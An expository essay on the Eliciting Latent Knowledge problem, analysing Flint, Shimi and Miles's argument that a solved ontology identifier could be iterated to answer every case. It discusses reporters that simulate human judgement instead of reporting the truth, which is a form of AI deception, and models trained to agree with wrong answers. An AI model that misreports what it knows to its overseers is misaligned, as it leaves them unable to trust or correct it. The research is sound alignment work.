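# Supposing Eliciting Latent Knowledge solved: a test of the problem statement

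## The ELK problem and the test of supposing it solved

Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) is the problem of how to train an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including things the people asking cannot check. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. ARC then asked for feedback, particularly on a sub-problem called ontology identification.

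*Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), a reply by Alex Flint, Adam Shimi and Robert Miles, supposed that the problem had been solved and asked what else the solution would make possible, rather than proposing a solution or criticizing someone else's. They argued that if a method could safely answer even one question beyond human reach, people could repeat it until it had answered all such questions. This seemed to them too much to expect, so they doubted that any such method can work from a limited set of easy examples.

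The three authors labelled the post early-stage technical work. They were hoping for an impossibility proof and admit that they did not get one. Part of the idea appeared slightly earlier, on 15 February, when Miles (2022) claimed in *Robert Miles's Shortform* that a machine cannot learn from value-free questions alone how human concepts extend to strange new situations. Miles credited conversations with Flint, Shimi and the researcher John Wentworth, and mentioned that Flint was working on a post that would move towards proving related claims.

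### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate them all by hand, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The AI searches through many action sequences, humans (or a model that imitates their judgements) rate the predicted videos, and the vault carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

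A plan may swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera, and the predicted video will still show a diamond on its pedestal. More cameras help, but a stronger search may find plans that defeat those too, and ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case. To predict correctly what the camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must somewhere represent the tampering, and that information is the latent knowledge.

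ARC's idea is to elicit the predictor's latent knowledge by attaching a second output, called a reporter, to its internal computation. The reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The obvious way to train it is on questions that humans can answer. A weak AI would run the vault, clumsily enough that people watching could always tell what happened, and their answers would serve as training data. The hope is that the reporter will still answer truthfully once the plans become too clever for anyone to follow.

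Two very different reporters pass this training. Christiano and colleagues describe them by assuming that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack". A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and reports which value of the human's variable matches its location. A human simulator ignores nearly all of the predictor's variables and works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

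The person always reaches the right conclusion on the training examples, so the two reporters give the same answers and the honest one, the direct translator, scores no better than the human simulator. If the human answers contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them. The reporters' answers differ only when a thief fakes what the camera shows so well that no viewer could tell. In that case, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

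Better training data is not enough. Christiano and colleagues consider having a human operator play tricks with the vault and label the results, since the operator knows things that an observer would miss. They also consider AI assistants that extend what humans understand. Each change brings in harder examples, but each time they can describe a human simulator that models a better-informed human and still fits the data. In the extreme case, the best available model of the world may contain nothing that a person would recognise as a diamond. Someone then has to work out how the model's variables correspond to human concepts, which is called ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or a model uses to represent the world.

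ARC uses the term only when the model does inference in a probabilistic net, while Flint, Shimi and Miles use it for models of any kind. ARC was also very unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty this case accounts for, and gave 50% and 5% as possible figures. Even at 5%, a proof that it can't be solved would matter a great deal, because ARC wants a method that works whatever form the predictor takes.

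ARC also limits the problem to narrow ELK, which covers only straightforward questions whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was going on. For example, if somebody secretly removes a chair at 7:05 and replaces it with an identical one, the answer that it is the same chair, and looks the same because nothing has happened to it, is plainly wrong. Narrow ELK rules out a reporter that gives this answer. But if an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, and ARC does not require the reporter to decide.

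More precisely, ARC wants a model that does the original model's job about as well and takes about as much computation to train and run. When asked a question, the model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks and do not formally define knowledge. They do not expect a formal statement of the problem until somebody has solved it.

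ELK was still open in 2026, when Anthropic listed it among alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works on formal mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, which it regards as the most promising approach to the ELK report's agenda. However, its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the attempt to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons as "mostly on the back burner". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

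### Assuming the answer

The method of the 2022 post is to assume that a solution exists, without asking how it works, and write down what it guarantees. The next steps are to derive what else someone who had the solution could do with it, and then to decide whether to believe the result.

Supposing a problem solved sometimes leads to a contradiction, which shows that nothing can meet the stated requirements. Alan Turing's proof about halting is the classic example. If a program could tell, for every program, whether it ever stops, you could use it to build a program that stops if and only if it never stops.

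Sometimes the supposed solution would also solve another problem already known to be hard, which shows that the original problem is at least as hard. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses a step of this kind. If a planner could always tell whether some sequence of moves leads from a start to a goal, it could also tell whether a program halts, by treating the program's configurations as states, its single steps as moves, and any halted configuration as the goal. Turing showed that no program can do this in general, so no such planner exists. If the halting problem were solvable but required a lot of computation, the argument would show only that the planning problem requires a lot of computation too.

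Sometimes the consequence is strange but not contradictory. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski showed that the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, makes it possible to cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Most mathematicians kept the axiom and gave up the intuition that every piece must have a volume. They could have rejected the axiom instead, because a surprising consequence shows only that either the assumption or the intuition must be given up, not which one.

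Flint, Shimi and Miles found no formal inconsistency in a solution to ontology identification, only a surprising consequence that they consider unreasonable, so their result depends heavily on whether it really is unreasonable. A second weakness is that ARC's problem statement is informal, so anyone who runs the test has to begin by supplying the guarantees a solution would provide. Even an outright contradiction would be evidence first against those guarantees, and against ELK only if every real solution had to provide them.

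ARC's own research method, which it describes as a game, is easy to confuse with this test. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it could produce instead. If the builder cannot show that the breaker's story is implausible, the builder abandons the strategy and starts again.

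Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 and awarded $274,000. One prize-winning proposal, from Sam Marks, imagines a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The thief tries repeatedly, faster each time, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are physically almost identical, so a direct translator answers questions about them in nearly the same way, while a human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal is therefore to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but may completely change the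 world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

That counterexample defeats one strategy but doesn't show that ELK is impossible. ARC allows that the game could end in a test case that defeats every algorithm anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible, but the game would reach that point one strategy at a time. Supposing that ELK is solved tests the problem statement itself, so a contradiction would rule out even strategies that nobody has thought of yet. However, the exercise gives a builder very little to work with.

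ARC has made the same supposition as Flint, Shimi and Miles, for the opposite purpose. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues suppose ELK solved to argue that the narrow version might be enough to steer a powerful AI. Asking the AI how good an action's consequences are lies far outside narrow ELK, so they propose an indirect method. A person uses the reporter to find out what would happen to them over the next day under each plan, such as whether they would eat or miss a meal. Based on such answers, the person picks someone to delegate to, by default a near-future version of themselves. That delegate picks the next one using the same AI's predictions, and so on through a long line of delegates who hopefully grow wiser. The AI then chooses its action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it. The result is a utility function, a score for outcomes, that covers even outcomes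 the first person could not have understood.

The construction is rough, and Christiano and colleagues present it as an illustration. It assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy. They accept that small errors could add up along the line, but regard this as a risk people already run whenever they make choices that shape who they will be tomorrow.

ARC sees more reason to look for a solution to ELK the more that solution would deliver, whereas Flint, Shimi and Miles treat a solution that delivers too much as a reason for doubt. The two positions are less opposed than they sound. In ARC's line of delegates, the people supply the preferences and the reporter supplies only facts. Flint, Shimi and Miles are troubled by a reporter that would seem to need some grasp of human values just to get the facts right.

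### A test that reached a contradiction

Panigrahy and Sharan apply the method in full to a different set of requirements. They prove that, under strict definitions, no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The system may answer a problem or abstain, and it is accurate if it never answers wrongly, however often it abstains. A group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate, whatever their grounds. It reasons at human level if it has a non-zero probability of solving each problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

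The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's proof of the incompleteness theorems. It is short if the system, A, is deterministic and always finishes. A's task is to decide whether a given program is well-behaved, meaning that it always halts. We can write a program G that runs A on G itself. If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever. Otherwise, G halts immediately.

Suppose A is accurate. It cannot answer "well-behaved", because G would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So A does something else, and G stops, which makes G well-behaved. The answer "not well-behaved" would therefore also be false, so A must abstain. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that G halts, but A can never give that answer. A human can therefore provably solve a problem that A cannot.

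The human's advantage depends entirely on the premise that A is accurate. Without that trust, nobody has a proof, which is why the theorem needs all three properties. Training an improved system to handle G does not help, because the same construction yields a new G for that system. Weakening the accuracy requirement does not help much either. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that state probabilities and need only come within 0.25 of the truth. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains.

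The theorem rules out less than it seems to. A system has human-level reasoning, as defined here, only if it solves every problem with a human proof, so failing on a single odd program disqualifies it. Panigrahy and Sharan grant that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that problems which refer back to the system may not be so far-fetched once systems are general enough.

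Flint, Shimi and Miles considered a similar route for ontology identification. The physicist David Wolpert has proved that a device inside a deterministic universe cannot infer the opposite of its own output, and they thought they could arrange their supposed solution to contradict this. They decided that such a contradiction would not be worth much, because it would show that the solution fails on Wolpert's self-referential questions, and someone who wants to know whether a diamond is in a vault doesn't need answers to those. They wanted a result about ordinary questions, which required them to spell out what a solution would guarantee.

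## What the authors count as a solution

Flint, Shimi and Miles require any solution to guarantee two things. Its reporter must never answer YES when the true answer is NO, and it must answer YES in at least one case that people cannot check for themselves. They call any method that meets both requirements an automated ontology identifier, however it works.

### Questions, cases and the two guarantees

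The definition starts from a single question, Q, stated in ordinary language because people have to answer it to produce the training data. Q is objective if it has a true answer, YES or NO, in every case in some set C. Whoever poses the question may exclude cases with no clear answer from C. T is the set of cases in C where the true answer is YES.

Each case consists of a plan π and sensor data, which the authors divide into observations X and predictions Y. The predictor takes X and π and outputs Y. In the SmartVault, X is the earlier video and Y the later video, but a predictor could also learn to fill in the bottom half of every frame from the top half. The authors expect predictors that learn such different tasks to pick up different facts about the world.

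The easy set, E ⊆ C, contains cases that people answer without error when they see X, Y and π. People must also be able to draw examples from E and tell whether a case belongs to it. E may therefore be much smaller than the set of all cases people would get right, since they often can't tell which of their answers are right. An identifier doesn't have to work for every easy set, because some are too trivial to generalise from.

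A decision boundary, B ⊆ C, is the set of cases that get the answer YES. B is conservative if B ⊆ T. A conservative reporter may still answer NO when the diamond is safe. The vault's owner then loses a usable plan, whereas a wrong YES could lose the diamond. The empty set is conservative, because a reporter that always answers NO never gives a wrong YES. E ∩ T is also conservative, and you get it by asking a person about every case in E and answering NO to everything else.

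B is helpful relative to E if B \ E is not empty, meaning that at least one YES falls outside the easy set. If B is also conservative, that YES must be correct, so a reporter can be both conservative and helpful only if T contains something outside E.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A program that memorises the training examples and outputs NO for everything else is conservative but has learned nothing. A program that outputs random answers is helpful, because it will almost certainly output YES somewhere outside E, but its answers are useless. Meeting both requirements is hard because the program must output at least one new YES with no risk of a false one.

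### What the predictor has to contribute

The authors assume that the predictor is deterministic and record its program trace, Z, for the reporter to read. The trace holds the intermediate values of the computation along with X, Y and π. For a neural network, Z might be the activation of every neuron. The predictor does useful computation for Q, relative to E, if there is some simple function f of the trace whose YES cases form a conservative and helpful decision boundary. In symbols, let B_f = {c ∈ C : f(Z(c)) = YES}. Then B_f ⊆ T, and B_f \ E must not be empty.

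In the SmartVault, Q is whether the diamond is in the vault at the end, and E contains the plans that use only one actuator. The predictor might be a recurrent neural network, which processes the video step by step. One candidate for f averages neurons 137 and 199 and answers YES if they were active when the network produced its final output. If f answers YES on the trace of any possible case where the diamond is gone, it is not conservative. If it doesn't answer YES on the trace of any possible case where the plan uses two or more actuators, it is not helpful.

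In the authors' other example, the predictor has learned from human translations to translate Hungarian essays into English, and Q is whether an essay is about astrology. X is the essay, Y is the translation, and π is a set of historical and linguistic notes that a planner attaches to help the reader. E contains the essays that use only a child's vocabulary. People can translate the harder essays too, but they can't always tell what an essay is about, because one about astrology may never use the word. The authors hope that a good translator has to keep track of the topic, and that f could be as simple as checking whether neuron 548 was active at any point.

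An automated ontology identifier receives a predictor that does useful computation and a finite set Q of cases from E with their correct answers. It must return a reporter whose decision boundary is conservative and helpful. The definition states that a suitable f exists but does not specify which one. Testing every candidate on all the cases would not identify f, because nobody has the correct answers outside E.

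### The dispute over "simple"

The authors leave "simple" undefined, on the grounds that their argument works for any choice. The choice does decide where the difficulty falls, though.

If f only has to be computable, almost any predictor qualifies. For example, f can answer YES to the trace of one case outside E where the true answer is YES, and NO to every other trace. Provided that no case with a true NO has the same trace, this f is conservative and helpful, even though it uses nothing the predictor worked out. But you can't write it down unless you already know the answer to a case outside E, and the identifier has only easy examples, so the reporter is very hard to find when the bound is this loose.

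If f must instead be a circuit of some small fixed size, whatever the question, the identifier has far fewer candidates to search through. But f can then give the answer only if the predictor has already done nearly all the computation needed, leaving something close to the answer in a few of its internal values. Training a network to predict well does not ensure this.

A reader of the post objected that a strict bound might rule out the direct translator, which may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor. The objection is worth taking seriously because Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complex reporters and found that the penalty can favour the wrong one. The human simulator only has to contain the human's model of the world, so its size is fixed, while the direct translator grows with the predictor and at some point becomes the more complex of the two.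 For example, counting the people in a room takes little translation if the predictor represents solid bodies, more if it represents molecules, and still more if it represents atoms or fields.

Flint replied that the bound is meant to make the identifier's task easier. Without it, the predictor could be a lookup table, which stores an output for every input and computes nothing in between for a reporter to read. Flint granted that such a table wouldn't fit in the universe. But the authors hoped to prove impossibility, so they wanted to require as little of an identifier as they could. An identifier that works on all predictors also works on those that do useful computation, so proving the easier task impossible would prove the harder one impossible too.

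I think this answers the objection as far as the definition goes. If the human simulator is the only candidate simple enough, the predictor does no useful computation, because a human simulator answers YES whenever a faked video would fool people. The identifier then has no requirement to meet. Also, f doesn't have to be the direct translator, since one extra correct YES is enough. But everything now depends on finding suitable predictors, and the authors leave it to experiment whether anyone can.

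### Being right and being honest

By contrast, ARC objects only to an unambiguously wrong answer that the model knows is wrong. Christiano and colleagues add that the model must understand the question. They say the clearest sign that it knows an event happened is that it correctly predicts the event's visible effects while denying that the event happened.

Suppose a thief uses a trick that the predictor has never encountered and does not represent. The diamond is gone, but the predictor's variables still place it in the vault, so the direct translator answers YES. ARC still accepts this translator as a solution, and notes in its report that a direct translator will be wrong when the AI itself is fooled. The translator fails Flint, Shimi and Miles's definition, because one such case puts a member of B outside T.

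In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the one that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent observes. An agent that puts the chance of the diamond being there at 51% is honest when it answers YES, even if the diamond is gone. An agent that doesn't know everything may not be able to always answer truthfully, but it can always answer honestly. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, an agent with enough information gives honest answers that are always true once its capability passes some threshold.

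In another respect, the 2022 definition is weaker than ARC's. A reporter that answers YES in one hard case and NO in all the others can qualify, even if the predictor plainly represents the diamond as safe in thousands of them. ARC would count each of those NOs as a failure. So a solution in one sense may not be a solution in the other. The difference disappears if the predictor has the right answer in every case in C, because the direct translator then answers YES in exactly the cases in T.

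The authors' remedy is to qualify the question: "If the predictor is perfectly accurate in this case, does X hold?" When the predictor is wrong, the condition fails, and a YES is no longer a false answer. This works only if "accurate" covers more than the predicted video. Suppose the thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, and the predictor fails to predict the swap but predicts that the video will show a diamond on the pedestal. The camera shows just that, so the prediction was accurate, but the direct translator answers YES when the true answer is NO.

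To exclude this case, "accurate" would have to mean that the predictor's internal variables match the world. But to say when they match, you need to know what they stand for, and ontology identification is the task of finding that out. A more careful wording might avoid this circularity, but the post doesn't give one. Either way, the vault's owner would get only a conditional answer and would need a separate reason to trust the predictor before carrying out the plan.

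### Reading answers from inside a model

A reporter's answers in training can't show which kind of reporter it is. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for training strategies that are indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. Such a strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training, even if it makes none in training. They assume the agent and its developers share the same variables, so the problem arises even without an ontology mismatch. One way to avoid it is to use the program trace to choose between agents based on their internal computation.

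The nearest experimental counterpart of f is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and scores how likely a statement is to be true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether probes work beyond their training questions. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, giving 96 models that answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained the probes on Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested them on the hardest quarter with "Bob" in the prompt.

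They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best type of probe trained on the easy questions reached 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's errors reached 0.53, and one that had learned from correct answers in Alice's contexts reached 0.87, so training on the easy questions recovered about 75% of the difference between those two. The share ranged from 92% for judging whether reviews were positive to 40% for science questions. Probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was going to output instead of what was true. Alice's easy answers are consistent with either, much as ARC's training data fit both the direct translator and the human simulator.

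These numbers are encouraging evidence that models hold usable information, but they do not directly show whether a probe meets the two guarantees. A probe with an AUROC of 0.79 could meet the definition if its highest-scoring cases were all true, because someone could set the threshold for YES just below them. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 could fail if one false statement had the highest score, because any threshold low enough to produce a YES would produce a wrong one.

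More recent work has strengthened the encouraging part. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, comparing them with a classifier that uses only the wording of each statement. The probes were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. On statements about Spanish–English translation, the wording classifier had 0.49 accuracy, no better than chance, while the probes reached 0.97 in models of both 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models clearly represent something close to truth that carries over from one subject to another.

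A probe's accuracy doesn't always carry over to new kinds of statements, and its training score may not reveal the problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onwards. When the statements contained a "not", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers handled the negated statements well, but someone testing only on the original statements would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

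Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for conditions under which these methods fail. They tested probes trained on easy labelled examples, and methods that use no labels, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem. Adding a remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's judgments matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

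The most important result for conservativeness comes from Canavan and colleagues' tests on a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions that have no objective answer. A cautious reporter would give the opinions middling scores and give extreme scores only to the maths. Every method they tested without correct labels for the mixture was about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. Their most encouraging result was that a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers separated safe from malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87 in the larger model, but only 0.67 in the smaller one.

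Using no labels at all also has a limit. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the researchers pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, then used a method with no human labels to pick the better poem of each pair. It did no better than guessing. A very simple function of the trace would have been enough, since the word "sun" appears in the text, but nothing in the method indicated which concept the researchers had in mind. In the 2022 definition, the examples from E have to supply that information.

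Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, worked on a model's outputs instead of its internals, and their error measure is close to a direct count of violations of conservativeness. Their model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and training rewarded it even for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers then described an evaluator stricter than any in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without such descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the habit of agreeing persisted. This is real progress, but the error rate is still high for such easy sums.

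A low error rate protects much less once a planner searches through many plans. Suppose a reporter wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand, independently each time. A search that tries 10,000 bad plans will then almost certainly find at least one that passes, and if that plan also produces the best-looking video, the vault will carry it out. Such experiments are also limited to questions that someone can answer, because researchers need the answers to score a probe. The "hard" questions can therefore only be hard for the people or data that supplied the training labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no such answers exist, a method may fail without anyone noticing.

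## How one guaranteed step could lead to answers for every case

Flint, Shimi and Miles argue that asking a reporter for even one extra YES is asking a great deal, because a YES that cannot be wrong is as good as a human answer and can be added to the training data for another round.

### The repeated step

The procedure starts with an easy set E₀ and the decision boundary B₀ = E₀ ∩ T, the easy cases where people answer YES. It draws training examples from E₀, finds a predictor that does useful computation relative to E₀, and gives both to the automated ontology identifier, which returns a reporter whose YES cases form a set B₁. B₁ is conservative, so B₁ ⊆ T, and helpful, so it contains at least one case outside E₀.

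We can now answer YES to every case in B₀ or B₁ and remain conservative, because the union of two subsets of T is also a subset of T. The easy set grows to E₁ = E₀ ∪ B₁. People still can't judge the added cases by looking at them, but they can run the reporter, and whenever it answers YES, they know that the case belongs to E₁ and that YES is correct. They can then draw new training examples from B₁, train another predictor, and look in its trace for a reporter that is helpful relative to E₁. Repeating this for n rounds gives n predictors, each with its own reporter, and the collection answers YES if any reporter does.

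Each round needs a new predictor because a reporter that only repeats the old YES cases no longer counts as helpful, and the old predictor may provide no further help. Eliciting Latent Knowledge suggests recording other kinds of sensor data, dividing the data differently into X and Y, or trying other architectures. It has no theory of which prediction problems lead to useful computation for a given question. The identifier also has to keep working as E grows, although its definition allows it to fail on some easy sets.

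### The fixed point, and a slip in its premise

A fixed point is a stage at which another round changes nothing. The paper claims that a fixed point B of the process that starts from E₀ answers every case correctly if, for every easy set E that contains E₀, except E = C, people can find a predictor that does useful computation relative to E.

The process leaves B unchanged only when nobody can find a predictor that does useful computation relative to the current E. By the premise, this happens only if E = C or E does not contain E₀. But E began as E₀ and has only grown, so it still contains E₀, and therefore E = C.

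A small example shows that this isn't quite right. Let C be ten cases, numbered 1 to 10. The true answer is YES for cases 1 to 7, and E₀ = {1, 2, 3, 10}.

| Round | New YES cases | Easy set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1, 2, 3, 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 to 4, 10 |
| 2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 6, 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 to 7, 10 |

After round 3, the collection answers YES to cases 1 to 7 and NO to the rest, so all ten answers are right. The process has stopped, but E does not equal C. Cases 8 and 9 never enter E because the process adds only cases that receive a YES.

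The premise fails because it requires a useful predictor for every E short of C. Once E contains 1 to 7, no correct YES is left to add, so no useful predictor can exist. The premise also fails for any other question with a NO case outside E₀, which includes nearly every question worth asking. We therefore can't conclude anything about those questions from the claim as stated.

We can also use the definitions to repair this, by exempting every E that already contains all of T. Then, if the process stops, T ⊆ E, so every case in T has a YES from a person or a reporter. Conservativeness rules out any other YES, so B = T and every answer is right, which is the intended conclusion.

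A NO is certain only once the process has finished, and people can't tell whether it has finished or they have just failed to find the next predictor. They could get certain NOs by running the process on the opposite question, whether the diamond is missing, if suitable predictors exist for that question too. In the example, this would bring in 8 and 9.

### Whether the process ever finishes

The authors acknowledge that the claim describes a fixed point without showing that the process reaches one. If C is finite, the repaired premise guarantees that it does, because each round adds at least one YES case, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of YES cases outside E₀.

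That number may be enormous. One reader imagined a vault with 500 on–off actuators and 2⁵⁰⁰ possible states, half of them safe. Adding one state per round would take about 10¹⁵⁰ rounds, and the reader estimated that the universe could have completed only about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Flint accepted the arithmetic but replied that the argument is about what is possible in principle. If an identifier's guarantees imply that people could extrapolate that far given unlimited time, that is already a reason to doubt the guarantees.

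An infinite C causes a more serious problem. Another reader took the Hungarian essays and limited E₀ to simple essays of under 100,000 characters. If an essay ends in a space, the improvement rule deletes that space and classifies what is left. Each round handles essays one character longer than the round before, and each is conservative and helpful, since a trailing space never changes what an essay is about. After infinitely many rounds, the resulting classifier strips all trailing spaces and then applies the original classifier. It still answers NO to a 200,000-character essay on astrology that ends in a full stop. So this limit is not a fixed point, and a process can keep improving forever and still miss almost all cases.

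Flint agreed, and suggested putting a measure on the cases and requiring each reporter to settle some percentage of those that remain. At 10% per round, less than 1% would remain after 44 rounds. But this is a much stronger requirement for an identifier than one new YES, so a proof that no identifier can meet it would not rule out more modest solutions to ELK.

### What a single error does

No trained system is likely to be perfectly conservative. Suppose that each round has a 99% chance of producing a reporter with no wrong YES. If the rounds are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for 100 rounds and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 rounds. Errors also spread. The identifier's guarantee holds only for error-free training data, so after one wrong YES enters the data, later reporters have no guarantee. Later reporters also can't reverse a YES, because the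 collection's answer is YES if any one reporter's answer is.

As a remedy, Flint proposes training several predictor–reporter pairs on the same data and accepting a YES only when all of them agree. If two reporters each wrongly approve 1% of bad cases, and their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.01% of bad cases.

The difficulty is that the reporters' errors may not be independent. A reader constructed an example in which extra reporters don't help at all. The cases are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true answer is YES up to 0.5 and NO above it. Each reporter answers YES to its own random half of the numbers up to 0.5, but every reporter also wrongly answers YES to everything between 0.50 and 0.51. If we accept a YES only when all ten reporters agree on it, we accept about one in 1,024 of the correct YES answers and all of the wrong ones, so about 95% of the accepted answers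 are wrong.

Flint suggested making the errors more independent by using different sensors, such as cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and microphones. The reader answered that no two kinds of sensor data are completely different, since the same laws of physics underlie them all. ELK adds the more specific worry that all the reporters learn from the same people's answers. If each reporter has learned what a person would conclude, a thief who can fool people on every kind of sensor will fool every reporter.

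Requiring reporters to agree also removes the guarantee of helpfulness, because each reporter only has to supply one new YES. If one reporter adds case 4 and another adds case 5, they agree on nothing new and the round makes no progress.

Canavan and colleagues tried a related idea. They combined 128 or 256 probes of a single model by weighted vote, hoping that at least one probe tracked the truth. On the political statements, political leaning misled every method except some of these combinations, but the combinations did not do reliably well on the other tests.

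### Where new information would come from

Several readers objected that repetition can't create information, even if the process makes no errors. One of them described two worlds in which people give identical answers to every easy case, but the true answer to some harder case x is YES in one world and NO in the other. If the predictor's trace is also the same in both, the reporter can't tell the worlds apart, so a conservative reporter must answer NO to x in both.

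For example, suppose the cases are whole numbers and we know that the YES cases form one unbroken interval. People answer YES to 3 and 9 and NO to 0 and 12. The interval then starts at 1, 2 or 3 and ends at 9, 10 or 11, which leaves nine possibilities. All nine contain 4 to 8, so a reporter can safely answer YES to those five unlabelled cases. If we add these answers to the training data and repeat the step, the same nine intervals remain, because they all contain 4 to 8 already. Cases 1, 2, 10 and 11 stay undecided however often we repeat the step.

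Any further gain must come from a new predictor, which learns from sensor data that may contain information the labels lack. Suppose that only two simple functions of the predictor's trace fit the labels, one marking 2 to 10 and the other 1 to 11, and that one of them is right. Both mark 2 and 10, so those two cases are settled. But we have assumed that one of the functions is right, which is an assumption about the predictor that no label from the easy set can confirm.

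Flint shares the intuition that repetition can't work, and calls it the main motive for the post, but doesn't think the objection is conclusive. Someone who had already drawn every conclusion the data support would gain nothing by repeating the step. A real method doesn't draw them all at once, so the rounds might be a single Bayesian update (one revision of beliefs in light of the data) carried out in steps. The open question is then how much information the easy examples contain. Flint doubts that they contain enough to cover all of C, because of what extending a concept seems to require.

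Another of Flint's replies is weaker. Flint objected that the two-worlds argument would also make ordinary statistical learning impossible, since labelled photographs of cats and dogs never rule out that the question was about something slightly different. But an ordinary classifier, unlike a conservative reporter, is allowed to give a wrong YES, so it can answer according to whichever world is likelier. The post's appendix makes much the same point when it explains why an impossibility result for ELK would not rule out statistical learning.

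Flint also argued that a critic has to deny one of three things: that the question has a true boundary between YES and NO, that the reporter generalises beyond the easy set, or that the reporter stays conservative. Each is hard to give up, because "wrong YES" has no meaning without a true boundary, and dropping either of the other two makes the problem trivial.

The interval example satisfies all three but still stops after one round, because it lacks a supply of new predictors that do useful computation. A critic can therefore accept an identifier that works once but deny that such predictors can always be found. The authors think it would be rather surprising if at some point no prediction problem opened up even one new case. That seems less surprising if the remaining cases differ only in ways that no sensor records. If a thief could have swapped the diamond for a copy that looks the same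 to every sensor, no amount of training on sensor data will reveal whether it happened, so a conservative reporter has to answer NO.

### Learners that are never wrong but may abstain

Learning theorists have long studied programs that may decline to answer but must never answer wrongly. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) consider a learner whose final program answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner reliable if every "Yes" or "No" is correct, and useful if "I don't know" is rare.

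Their learner builds on its own earlier results without accumulating errors, as the repetition scheme requires. Their example is a simplified version of the US tax rules on who counts as a dependent. A teacher splits the concept into parts, such as "my child or my parent", and teaches one part per round. The learner keeps every formula that fits the examples so far instead of choosing one. In later rounds, it uses only examples on which all the formulas it kept for the earlier parts agree. The true formula is always among those kept, so whenever they all agree, they are right. However, the teacher provides new, correct labels in every round, whereas in the scheme of Flint, Shimi and Miles, human labels end at E₀.

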